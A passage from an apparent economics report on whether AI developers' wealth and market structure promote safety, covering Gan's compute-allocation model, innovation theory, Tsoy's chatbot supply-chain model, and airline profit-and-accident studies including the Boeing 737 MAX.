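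If the compute comes from customers, they get less service but capability advances on schedule. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have more time before each new level of capability, but each level also lasts longer, and customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's baseline, taking a percentage point from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than taking one from customers.

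The laboratory can take compute for safety from customers or from capability research, which delays the end of the 18-month period. After that period, it no longer needs compute for capability research. If customers can use the freed compute, a delay deprives them of a lot of service, so they lose less for a given reduction in danger when the safety compute comes directly from them. They lose less when it comes from capability research if they cannot use the freed compute, because the delay then has little effect on them. The loss is the same from either source when customers' share of compute after the period is 63.5%.

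The table gives the results when the regulator allows customers to lose about two months' worth of normal service over the period. The last row applies only if customers cannot use more than 45% of the compute.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, fixed shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
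| Customers pay, safety first | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51% |
| Capability research pays, fixed shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

Safety work is more valuable early because knowledge gained at the start reduces all the danger that follows. Customers also lose less from it then, because compute is scarce and models are weaker. This is why the safety-first rule can cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, without delaying capability.

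The 63.5% threshold rises if the regulator is willing to let customers lose more service, because each further cut hurts them more. It also rises if capability research starts with a larger share of compute, because removing a percentage point then causes less delay. If that share is above 64%, capability research is the better source regardless of how much customers can use. Gan applies this to Anthropic, whose accounts show that at least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the share for research could be below 64%.

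The fall from 75% to 51% depends on several judgments. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the same example, the chance of catastrophe is about 40% under strict safety regulation. Gan treats this as the chance that would remain after a 12-month pause and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. The safety-first rule would leave the chance at 58% if such a pause cut it only to 50%, and at 43% if the pause cut it to 30%.

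Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the 18-month period does, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help to align its successors. If the danger from the final model persisted and declined only as safety knowledge grew, the probability of catastrophe would be 99.98% at full speed and 99.25% under a fixed-share rule close to the one in the table. Gan's model includes no rivals that respond to what the laboratory does, and Gan assumes that the regulator can see and enforce how the laboratory uses its compute.

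### How fast safety improves with spending

In Gan's baseline, growth in compute speeds up capability research but not safety learning, which depends only on safety's share of the total. A laboratory that grows while keeping its shares constant therefore speeds up only its capability research. Gan also tries a version in which part of safety learning speeds up as the amount of safety compute grows. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is then 59%, compared with 75% in the baseline, and a fixed-share rule paid for by customers cuts it to 35%, compared with 58%. In a pessimistic version, safety research is much less productive, applies poorly to stronger models and also advances capability. The same rule then cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 98.6% to 98.1%.

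In Jensen and colleagues' model, if α and β are 0.5, a developer that increases its capability spending tenfold must also increase safety spending to keep its odds of avoiding a disaster constant. The required increase is about threefold if θ is 0.5 and about 32-fold if θ is 1.5. In the first case, safety's share of the budget could fall by about two-thirds without lowering those odds, but in the second even a constant share would be far too little. The hypothetical firm at the start of this report increased safety spending sixfold and capability spending a little more than tenfold, so its odds would improve by 36% in the first case and fall by 58% in the second.

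Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Many experiments have measured how performance improves with compute, but Jensen and colleagues write that there is far less research on how safety scales with it. They cite evidence that scores on some safety benchmarks follow a similar pattern, and one study in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly as models grew. But benchmark scores don't measure the probability of a disaster, and making a model bigger is different from spending more on safety. To test Gan's predictions, researchers would have to measure how much particular kinds of safety work reduce the assessed danger, which they cannot learn by counting a laboratory's papers.

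## Market structure and the incentive to invest in safety

Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether large firms or competitive markets produce more innovation. Safety research is a kind of innovation, so their results bear on AI developers. But capability research is innovation too, and a market that rewards innovation may speed up both. Applying most of these results to safety therefore requires asking whether the innovation makes AI safer or only more powerful, and whether the firm that pays for it earns anything in return.

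### What an incumbent gains from a new product

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that large firms were a more stable base for research than small competitive ones. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, find two reasons for this in his work. Competition reduces the profit a successful innovator can expect, and it leaves firms with less money for research. They add that the second reason applies only if firms cannot raise money elsewhere.

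Frontier developers can plainly raise money from investors, but investors fund work that they expect to earn a return. They have little reason to fund safety research that mostly benefits outsiders, so a developer's own profits may matter more for funding safety research than for funding innovation in general.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued instead that a monopolist has less incentive to innovate. Suppose an incumbent earns 80 from its product, and a new product that would replace it is worth 100. The incumbent gains only 20 by developing it, while an entrant with no existing product gains 100. If development costs 50, only the entrant will go ahead. Economists call this the replacement effect.

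Arrow's proof concerns inventions that cut production costs. It assumes that nobody can enter the monopolist's market and that an inventor in a competitive industry can charge every firm for using the invention. Under these assumptions, the monopolist always has the weaker incentive to invent, and its disadvantage is proportionally largest for small improvements. A monopolist restricts output to keep its price up, so it has fewer units on which to save money. Arrow allows one possible exception, because a monopolist may find it easier to keep the benefits of an invention to itself. This could matter for safety methods that rivals can copy from a published paper.

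The replacement effect applies to safety only when a safer product displaces an existing one. If a developer makes its current model safer and customers will pay 20 more for it, the developer gains the full 20. A secure incumbent may therefore be willing to repair the system it already sells but reluctant to replace it with a fundamentally safer design. It also has less reason to release a more powerful model quickly. Arrow considered slow innovation a drawback of monopoly, but it may be a benefit if new models are dangerous.

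A monopolist that introduces a new product can keep selling the old one alongside it and charge different customers different prices. *Product Innovation Incentives*, a theoretical comparison of monopoly and competition, gives conditions under which a monopolist gains more from introducing a new product than a competitor would. In the main example, this happens only if the new product is better than the old one. A dominant AI developer might therefore have a strong incentive to create a safer model for hospitals and banks while still selling the less safe one to everyone else.

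### What changes when a rival could get there first

Arrow's monopolist faces no threat of entry. Gilbert and Newbery showed in 1982 that such a threat can reverse his result. Suppose the incumbent would earn 100 if it developed the new product, but only 30 if a rival developed it and entered the market. The incumbent will pay up to 70 to develop it first. The rival would also earn 30 after entering, so it will pay at most 30. The incumbent can outbid the rival because a monopolist earns more (100) than two competing firms earn together (60).

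The two results differ in what happens if the incumbent does nothing. If it now earns 80 and there is a probability q that a rival will otherwise develop the product, the incumbent's gain from developing it is

100 − [80(1 − q) + 30q] = 20 + 50q.

The product is worth 20 to the incumbent when no rival is trying and 70 when a rival is certain to succeed. Once q, the rival's chance of success, is above 20%, the incumbent values the product more than the rival does.

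Gilbert (2006), one of the originators of this argument, lists its assumptions in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the field. The highest bidder must be almost certain to win a patent, the patent must block all other ways into the market, and the incumbent must start as a monopolist. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result also requires that firms cannot sell their patents. If they can, an entrant that is better at research wins the race.

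Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* shows that when research may fail, an incumbent tends to invest less than its challengers in a breakthrough that would make its existing product worthless. Suppose the incumbent earns 80 from that product, and the new one would earn 100 for whichever firm develops it. If a rival succeeds, the incumbent earns nothing. The incumbent therefore gains 20 + 80q from innovating, where q is the probability that the rival would otherwise succeed. This is less than the rival's gain of 100 unless the rival is certain to succeed.

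Frontier AI does not meet the conditions for Gilbert and Newbery's result, because several developers already compete and no patent keeps rivals out. Their reasoning still helps explain why a rich company might hurry. For example, an incumbent that would gain 20 from a more capable model if its market were secure would gain 70 if a rival were about to release one. The same threat could make the incumbent invest in safety, but only if customers would leave for a safer rival. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on this condition.

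A firm with a large lead may be able to relax. In some of the patent races that Gilbert reviews, a follower gives up once it is far enough behind, and the leader only has to avoid being overtaken. In others, the leader cuts its research spending and relies on what it has already learned, which gives followers a chance to catch up. Either leader would have slack that it could use for safety, but these models do not include safety and give the leader no reason to do so.

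### Evidence on competition and innovation

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that innovation rises and then falls as competition increases, a pattern known as the inverted U. They studied 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition by the average profit margin, treating a lower margin as a sign of more competition. Innovation peaked at a margin of about 5%, close to the median in their data.

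Innovation can also affect profit margins, so it is hard to tell which is the cause. The researchers therefore used changes in competition that came from government policy, including privatisations under Margaret Thatcher and the creation of the European single market, and still found an inverted U.

Their explanation combines Schumpeter's argument with Arrow's. Suppose a technological leader earns 100 and a firm that is behind earns nothing. When two firms are level and competition between them is mild, each earns 40, so getting ahead is worth 60. If competition becomes fierce and each earns 10, getting ahead is worth 90, so level firms innovate more. But for a firm that is behind, drawing level is now worth 10 instead of 40, so it innovates less. More competition therefore speeds up innovation when competition is mild, because most industries then consist of level firms, but slows it when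 competition is already intense, because most industries then have a leader and a laggard.

Later studies have not always found the same curve. Correa's *Innovation and competition* (2012) reanalysed the same data and found that more competition was associated with more innovation until the early 1980s, but found no relationship after that. Hashmi's *Competition and Innovation* (2013) found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. One possible reason is that technological gaps between firms were wider in the United States than in Britain.

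In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, Gelman (2025) reproduced the inverted U with different statistical methods, but only by assuming, as the original researchers did, that the curve has the same shape in every industry. Applying the curve to AI, which was not one of the 17 industries, depends heavily on that assumption. Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, and Van Reenen judge that the inverted U has held up "reasonably well", though they find that the relationship is more often positive than negative.

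The size of a firm and the competitiveness of its industry can also affect innovation separately. In earlier work with Richard Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen found that British industries produced more innovations when they became more competitive, but that within an industry, the firms with larger market shares innovated more. Their review, which summarises this work, also covers two studies of American competition policy. One found that innovation rose substantially after the government broke up the telephone company AT&T. The other found more innovation while price-fixing cartels were operating than after prosecutors stopped them, and attributed this to the extra money the cartel members had for research.

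None of these studies measured safety. A patent for a better brake counts the same as one for a faster engine. If the leading AI developers are closely matched, the theory predicts that tougher competition will make them work harder to get ahead. Whether that makes their products safer depends on what puts a developer ahead. So far, customers have mostly been able to compare what models can do, while the risk of a catastrophe is much harder for them to judge.

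### Spreading the cost of a safety method

More directly, a large firm can spread the cost of a safety method over more users. Suppose a method costs $50 million to develop and saves the firm $1 per user in refunds, complaints and lost business. The firm profits only if it has more than 50 million users. A firm with 10 million users would lose $40 million, and one with 500 million would gain $450 million.

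In *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, Cohen and Klepper (1996) used cost spreading to explain why larger firms within an industry do more research but get fewer innovations from each dollar. Many economists had concluded from this pattern that size was no advantage in research. Cohen and Klepper pointed out that a large firm can profit from projects that would be unprofitable for a small firm, and that these extra projects lower its average return.

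The table applies this to four hypothetical safety methods, each costing $50 million.

| Saving per user | Value with 100 million users | Value with 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $100 million | $1 billion |
| $0.40 | $40 million | $400 million |
| $0.10 | $10 million | $100 million |
| $0.04 | $4 million | $40 million |

The smaller firm develops only the best method and spends $50 million on safety, or 50 cents per user. The larger firm develops three methods and spends $150 million, or 15 cents per user. If both firms charge the same price, the larger one also spends a smaller share of its revenue on safety, yet its product is safer. A fall in that share therefore doesn't always mean that a firm is taking less care.

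Cost spreading works just as well for capability research. A $50 million improvement that brings in an extra $1 per user also pays for itself above 50 million users, so growth gives a developer more reason to do both kinds of research and does not necessarily favour safety. Cohen, Levin and Mowery (1987), in *Firm Size and R&D Intensity*, found that the size of a firm and of its business units explained less than 1% of the variation in research spending relative to sales, while the industry explained nearly half. Size did affect whether a business unit did any research. If safety research follows the same pattern, growth would help a small developer start a safety programme but would not raise the share of its budget that goes to safety.

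The advantage also depends on the kind of innovation. In *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries* (1996), Cohen and Klepper argue that a firm's current size matters more for research on production processes than for research on new products. Process improvements are harder to sell to other firms and bring in fewer new customers, so most of their value comes from the firm's existing output. Similarly, the value of a method that prevents costly errors in a model already in use comes mostly from that existing use. But a small developer could profit from a safety feature if it attracted many new customers or if larger companies would pay for a licence.

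Whatever its size, a firm interested only in profit has no incentive to prevent harm to outsiders that costs it nothing, and this harm grows with the number of users. Suppose another method costs $50 million to develop and would prevent $5 of harm to outsiders for each user but save the firm nothing. With 500 million users, it would prevent $2.5 billion of harm, but the firm would still not develop it unless it were liable for that harm.

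### Which customers decide the level of quality

Even when all the harm falls on customers, a monopolist may choose the wrong level of safety. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a monopolist charging everyone the same price chooses quality to suit the marginal customer, who is only just willing to buy. The benefit to customers as a whole depends instead on how much the average customer values quality.

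Suppose a monopolist offers a chatbot to 100 million people. Half are cautious professionals who would pay up to $20, and half are casual users who would pay up to $15. The monopolist charges $15 and sells to everyone. A safety improvement is worth $8 to each professional and $1 to each casual user, or $450 million in total. But the monopolist can raise its price by only $1 without losing the casual users, so it gains $100 million. If the improvement costs $200 million, the monopolist will not make it, even though customers value it at more than twice the cost.

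A monopolist can also overinvest. If the cautious people are the ones hesitating to buy, and the enthusiasts would stay at a higher price, the monopolist can raise its price by up to $8 and would be willing to spend up to $800 million on an improvement that customers value at $450 million. A developer trying to win over nervous businesses might therefore invest heavily in the kinds of safety those businesses notice. Spence's result concerns quality that buyers can recognise, so it gives no reason to expect similar investment against dangers they cannot see.

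### A model provider and its business customers

Unlike these general theories, Tsoy's model, in which competing travel agencies use one provider's chatbot, is directly about safety. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and the agencies decide how much safety training to add before they compete for customers. The cost of accidents for each unit that an agency sells is

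b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the amount of training data that the provider uses for safety and k is the amount that the agency adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general data is less useful to an agency than its own. A higher β means that accidents fall faster as training increases.

Each agency has a target level of safety and makes up any shortfall left by the provider's training. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from rivals. Because each agency ignores its rivals' losses, competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

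How far the agencies' safety level exceeds the one that maximises industry profit depends on the number of agencies. Suppose β = 1 and the agencies' services are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). Under Tsoy's formulas, the safety level is 29% above the profit-maximising one with two agencies and 91% above it with five. But the safety level is about 20% lower with five agencies than with two, because each agency earns less and so gains less from lower costs. Competition can therefore make products less safe even when it leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise industry profit.

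Tsoy also compares the agencies' choice with the level of safety that maximises the combined gains of businesses and consumers, leaving out any harm from accidents that the businesses do not pay for. In the same example, two agencies invest 6% too little by this standard and five invest 9% too much. Counting the rest of the harm to consumers usually raises the best level of safety, so some of the apparent excess may be justified. But if training can do little to prevent the harm, the best level may be lower, because safer chatbots increase sales, which leads to more accidents.

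Market growth has a similar double effect in Tsoy's model. For any value of β, it makes each use safer but increases the number of accidents. If β = 1 and the market becomes four times as large, the agencies' target doubles and the accident rate halves. But people use the chatbots four times as much, so the total number of accidents doubles.

When ρ is 0.5, a provider that has half the bargaining power over fees and charges a flat subscription does about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. While the agencies are adding training of their own, this shortfall raises the cost of safety, because every agency has to do work that the provider could have done once for all of them, but it does not make the final product less safe. A provider with enough clients may do so much training that the agencies add none, and any shortfall then does reduce safety.

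This affects what regulation can achieve. A minimum standard for the finished chatbots raises safety if it is above the agencies' own target. A minimum standard for the provider's model may only lead the agencies to invest less in safety, leaving the chatbots as safe as before. The same is true of a small subsidy to the provider while the agencies are still investing, but a subsidy to the agencies makes the chatbots safer. Very strict rules could make the technology unprofitable and drive firms out. Tsoy assumes that regulators can enforce every standard perfectly.

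Fines for accidents also increase investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider charges the agencies more to cover it. This applies only to costs that someone in the supply chain already pays, not to harm that everyone in it currently ignores.

Tsoy argues that competition among model providers would barely change their incentive to invest in safety. An agency that could switch providers would negotiate a lower fee, but a safety improvement would still raise that fee by as much as before. The argument assumes that switching is costly, since otherwise providers would compete away all their profit. It is also strongest if each provider keeps as many clients as before. If several providers divided the clients among them, each would collect fewer fees to cover the cost of safety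 training and, by Tsoy's formulas, would do less of it.

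## Aviation: airline profits, accident rates and the Boeing 737 MAX

Studies of competition and innovation mostly count patents. Airlines allow a more direct test of whether money makes a company safer. Even privately owned American airlines must disclose their financial results, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent government agency, records their accidents. The first economists to use such data found no clear link between an airline's profits and its safety, but their data covered few airlines over short periods, and accidents are rare.

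### Profit margins and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, assembled a larger sample, covering 35 big American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. An accident is officially defined as an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages an aircraft. Each airline averaged 1.35 accidents a year, and about one in eight accidents was fatal.

Rose assumed that every flight carries a small risk, which depends on the airline's finances and on where and how it flies. The expected number of accidents in a year is then

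departures × e^(a + b × profit margin + other factors).

Profit margin here means operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident can reduce profit in the year it happens, which could make low profits look like a cause of accidents. The other factors were the average length of flights, the airline's accumulated experience, its share of international flights and whether it was an Alaskan airline. Alaskan airlines had about three and a half times as many accidents per flight as comparable airlines elsewhere. A separate estimate for each year allowed for changes that affected every airline, such as better aircraft or stricter rules.

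Rose estimated b at −0.969. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) could expect 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The result narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. The link with fatal accidents looks stronger, though the estimate is less precise. In *Fear of Flying?*, a review of the research, Rose (1991) calculated that a margin five percentage points higher was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and more than 15% fewer fatal ones.

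To test whether good management explains both higher profits and fewer accidents, Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average. The estimated effect of profits on accidents became larger and more precise, so lasting differences between well-run and badly run airlines cannot explain it, though a change of managers within an airline still could.

### Why profit matters more at smaller airlines

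The table shows the effect of a five-point rise in margin at airlines of different sizes, calculated from the estimates that compare each airline with its own average. Incidents are hazardous events that do not result in an accident, and the incident figures cover 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986.

| Airline size | Departures a year | Change in accidents | Change in reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
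| Small | Under 75,000 | −13% | −19% |
| Medium | 75,000 to 225,000 | −9% | −13% |
| Large | Over 225,000 | −3% | +4% |

For accidents, the differences between the three groups could be due to chance, and the effect at large airlines is indistinguishable from zero. For incidents, the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But airlines report many incidents themselves, and careful airlines may report more of them, so the rise at the largest airlines could reflect more honest reporting. If struggling airlines hide incidents, the true effect at small and medium airlines is larger than the estimates.

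Rose suggests several reasons why the largest airlines' safety depends less on their profits. They may have more money in reserve or find it easier to borrow in a bad year. They fly so often that their accident records are a better guide to how safe they are, which makes it harder to skimp on safety unnoticed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, may also watch them more closely. The data are not enough to tell which of these reasons matters most.

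Size by itself made little difference, since small, medium and large airlines had similar estimated accident rates at a margin of zero. Being large seems to have helped an airline stay safe in bad years rather than made it safer in good ones. Even the "small" airlines in this sample were large for the industry, because Rose had to leave out the commuter airlines that served small towns.

### Deregulation and new airlines

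In 1978 the United States began to let airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes. Critics feared that price competition would lead airlines to neglect safety. In the review, Rose found that accident rates kept falling at about the same pace. Among the established airlines, accidents per million departures fell by 54% between the 1970s and the first half of the 1980s, and accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%. If airlines had been cutting maintenance dangerously, equipment failures should have caused a larger share of accidents. A study of 42 jet engines found that airlines did wait longer between workshop visits, but the engines were no more likely to shut down.

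New airlines had a higher passenger death rate than established ones. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger on an established airline had about a 1 in 11.8 million chance of dying on a domestic jet flight. On the 19 new airlines studied, the chance was 1 in 870,000, almost 14 times as high. But the new airlines' figure is based on only three fatal accidents, each on a different airline.

When researchers counted all accidents, new airlines did no worse than established ones. One analysis estimated that their accident rate was less than half that of established airlines after adjusting for other differences, possibly because regulators inspected newcomers more closely. A new company can raise money much faster than it can gain experience, and inexperience may explain some of the fatal accidents. Rose's earlier data show that airlines with more flying experience had fewer.

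Commuter airlines are a better guide to how small firms behave, and they were more dangerous. From 1979 to 1985, they had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 on the large established airlines. Yet the commuter airlines in a network run by Allegheny, a larger airline, matched the jet airlines' safety record. After the FAA tightened its rules on pilots, training and maintenance in the late 1970s, the death rate on commuter airlines fell by more than half. Small firms could apparently fly safely when a larger partner or a regulator held them to a higher standard.

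### Airlines close to their profit targets

Peter Madsen, a professor of organisational leadership at Brigham Young University (BYU), measured how far each airline was from a profit target based on its recent performance. Earlier researchers had asked whether safety rises or falls steadily with profit, which Madsen thought was the wrong pattern to look for. His study covered 133 American airlines, which had 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, accidents were most likely when profits were very close to the target. Each 10% deviation in either direction went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. The pattern also appeared in a separate analysis of 5,829 less serious incidents.

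Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety to reach a target. People tend to take risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it. An airline far above its target does not need to take those risks, and one far below has little hope of reaching it that way.

This result can be consistent with Rose's. Suppose an airline exactly on its profit target has 3.5 accidents per million departures. If the rate falls by 7% for every 10% that profits deviate from the target, airlines 20% above or below it have about 3.0. Profit would then appear to improve safety if a researcher compared the airline on target with the one above, and to worsen it if the comparison was with the one below. A straight line fitted to all three would show no relationship. Rose's finding would follow if most of the variation in that sample came from airlines above their targets. Nobody has shown that it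 did, and the two researchers also studied different periods and measured profit differently.

Another possible explanation is that money affects different safety decisions in different ways. Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve studied what airlines did after an accident that destroyed an aircraft. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that less profitable airlines were more likely to sell aircraft and replace them with models they considered more reliable. Among airlines with good safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55%, and those with high profits by 29%.

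Senior managers decide whether to replace a fleet, and they know that another crash could put a financially weak airline out of business. Everyday cost-cutting happens at lower levels of the company, where its connection to a crash is harder to see. A shortage of money could therefore make routine work more dangerous while making senior managers more cautious about a visible threat. A profitable airline is under less pressure to react to a scandal because it can survive one.

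Madsen's result suggests that extra funding may not make AI developers safer, because a rich company can be as close to its target as a poor one. Investors and managers expect more as a company grows. Madsen expects the same pattern in other dangerous industries, including nuclear power and mining, but did not test it there.

### What later studies add

International studies tend to support Rose. Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues (2020) examined 110 airlines in 26 countries and found that more profitable ones had fewer accidents. Khadivar, Murphy and Walker (2024), in *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, found the same among 372 airlines in 70 countries, as well as fewer accidents at airlines with qualified directors and stable leadership. The two studies are not fully independent, because Walker worked on both and they cover many of the same years.

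American data from recent decades are less clear. Wang, Hofer and Dresner (2013), in *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry*, tested whether financially healthier airlines spend more on safety and whether that spending prevents accidents. They found good evidence that safety spending prevents accidents, but none that financial health affects either spending or accidents. Airlines also changed their safety spending in response to accidents. These results suggest that how a company uses its money matters more than how much it has.

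In *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents* (2024), Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez studied 94 American airlines from 1991 to 2018. Airlines have no accidents in most three-month periods, so they estimated the chance of having none separately from the number that otherwise occur. Airlines with higher margins were more likely to have none, but when they did have accidents, they were expected to have more. Simpler methods applied to the same data linked higher margins to more accidents, the reverse of Rose's result.

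When the researchers divided the airlines into four groups by profit margin, the two middle groups had the most accidents. The expected number of accidents per quarter was 0.05 for airlines with low margins, 0.20 and 0.21 for the two middle groups, and 0.08 for airlines with high margins. This resembles Madsen's pattern, but the figures are per airline, not per flight, so the middle groups may have had more accidents only because they flew more.

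A better way to test whether financial pressure causes accidents is to study a pressure that airlines cannot control. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) uses the price of jet fuel, which makes up 20% to 30% of an airline's costs. From 1990 to 2014, a 10% rise in the price was followed three months later by 8% to 9% more accidents and serious incidents across the American industry. The typical month had five, so this is about one more every two months. The effect was statistically significant only with the three-month delay, which makes it less certain.

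Stamolampros then asked whether higher fuel prices led managers to cut corners or made employees more stressed and prone to error. As fuel prices rose, inspectors found more violations of workplace health and safety rules at airlines, and months with more violations had more accidents. Employees' satisfaction, measured from 2,718 online reviews, did not predict accidents. These results point to managers' decisions, but the test of the stress explanation was weaker because the reviews covered only 80 months. The study also found somewhat fewer accidents when fewer airlines dominated the market, but this could be due to chance.

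Together, these studies give moderate support to the idea that financial pressure makes airlines less safe, but much less to the idea that an airline with plenty of money becomes safer as it gets richer.

### Why Boeing put new engines on an old aircraft

Boeing was a large, profitable company when it developed the 737 MAX. In 2018, the year of the first crash, it made a profit of $10.5 billion on revenue of $101 billion. Airbus was its only serious rival in the world market for large passenger jets.

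In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with new engines that would burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, for years a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 jets from Airbus. Within weeks Boeing gave up that idea and decided to fit the 737 with new engines, which would cost much less than developing a new aircraft and reach airlines years sooner.

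Like the follower in Armstrong and colleagues' model, Boeing was close enough to the leader to have a reason to hurry. It also had a profitable product to protect. The 737 dated from 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth variation. The FAA could approve the MAX by amending the existing certificate rather than certifying a whole new aircraft.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of what followed. Committee staff obtained about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews over 18 months. The staff worked for the Democratic majority, so the report is not bipartisan, but much of it is based on Boeing's own documents.

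Boeing promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would need only a short computer course to fly the MAX. This was a strong selling point because simulator time is expensive. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount on each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Every new feature that pilots would have to learn about therefore put at risk the price and the schedule, which managers tracked with a countdown clock.

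### The flight-control software and its approval

The new engines were larger, and Boeing had to mount them further forward. In some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the aircraft's nose up, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, the software pushed it down. The pilots could pull it up, but a few seconds later the software would push it down again. The aircraft carried two of these sensors, and comparing their readings would have revealed the fault.

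The House Committee found that Boeing planned to play down MCAS, rejected an indicator light for it and removed references to it from the information given to pilots. Boeing assumed pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". The chief project engineer approved the software without fully understanding it.

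The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do part of the work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays them and controls their careers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

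The committee called this regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. Boeing's size made it harder to regulate in one respect, because the FAA depended on the company's expertise and Boeing was the only American maker of large passenger jets.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

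Boeing's software was one of several causes. Indonesian investigators also found faults in Lion Air's maintenance, in the crew's response and in the work of an American company that had repaired the sensor. But a single faulty sensor should not have been able to set off such a sequence. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, and the committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

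### What the crashes cost Boeing

Aviation companies' share prices had usually fallen only slightly after accidents. According to Rose's review, an airline's shares lost about 1.5% of their value in the two days after a fatal accident, or $12 million in 1990 dollars. After an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, shares in its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell by about 10%, and they fell by another 10% when the FAA grounded the entire DC-10 fleet. Another DC-10 crashed in 1989, but the FAA let the fleet keep flying, and the crash had no visible effect on the manufacturer's shares. Companies may therefore have had more to fear from the regulator than from their customers.

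The 737 MAX fits this pattern on a far larger scale. The FAA grounded it for 20 months, and in January 2020 Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion, including compensation to airlines and the expense of slower production. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Only $244 million of this was a fine, about nine days of Boeing's 2018 profit.

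Boeing could pay for the harm it caused, so it was not judgment-proof, but it still took too little care. A precaution costing $200 million would have paid for itself if it had reduced the chance of an $18 billion loss by just over one percentage point. Boeing's managers had the money for such a precaution and, in hindsight, a strong financial reason to take it. They probably underestimated the risk because they were focused on cost, schedule and training.

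Boeing (2020) said in response to the committee's report that it had been strengthening its safety culture and had adopted many recommendations from outside reviews. The redesigned software compares both sensors and can no longer push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing said the revised design had received more than 375,000 hours of engineering and testing and 1,300 test flights (Insurance Journal, *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for 'Horrific Culmination' of Failures*, 2020). The company could afford thorough work on the system but did much of it only after 346 people had died.

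The changes did not solve all of Boeing's problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight over Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing after work at Boeing's factory. The FAA capped Boeing's monthly MAX production. The Justice Department later said that Boeing had broken the 2021 settlement. The two sides then reached a new agreement worth $1.1 billion, and a judge dismissed the criminal case in November 2025.

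By the time of the panel accident, Boeing had lost money for five years in a row. It designed MCAS when it was rich and failed to refit the bolts when it was struggling, so neither wealth nor poverty explains both failures. Airbus's record also weakens any simple claim about size. Airbus was a giant in the same two-firm market, but its A320neo had no comparable disaster. However, Airbus had the advantage of announcing its plane first, and the plane stood higher off the ground, which left more room for large engines. The single case of Boeing shows that size and wealth are not enough to ensure safety, but it does not show that they cause recklessness.

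### What aviation has that AI lacks

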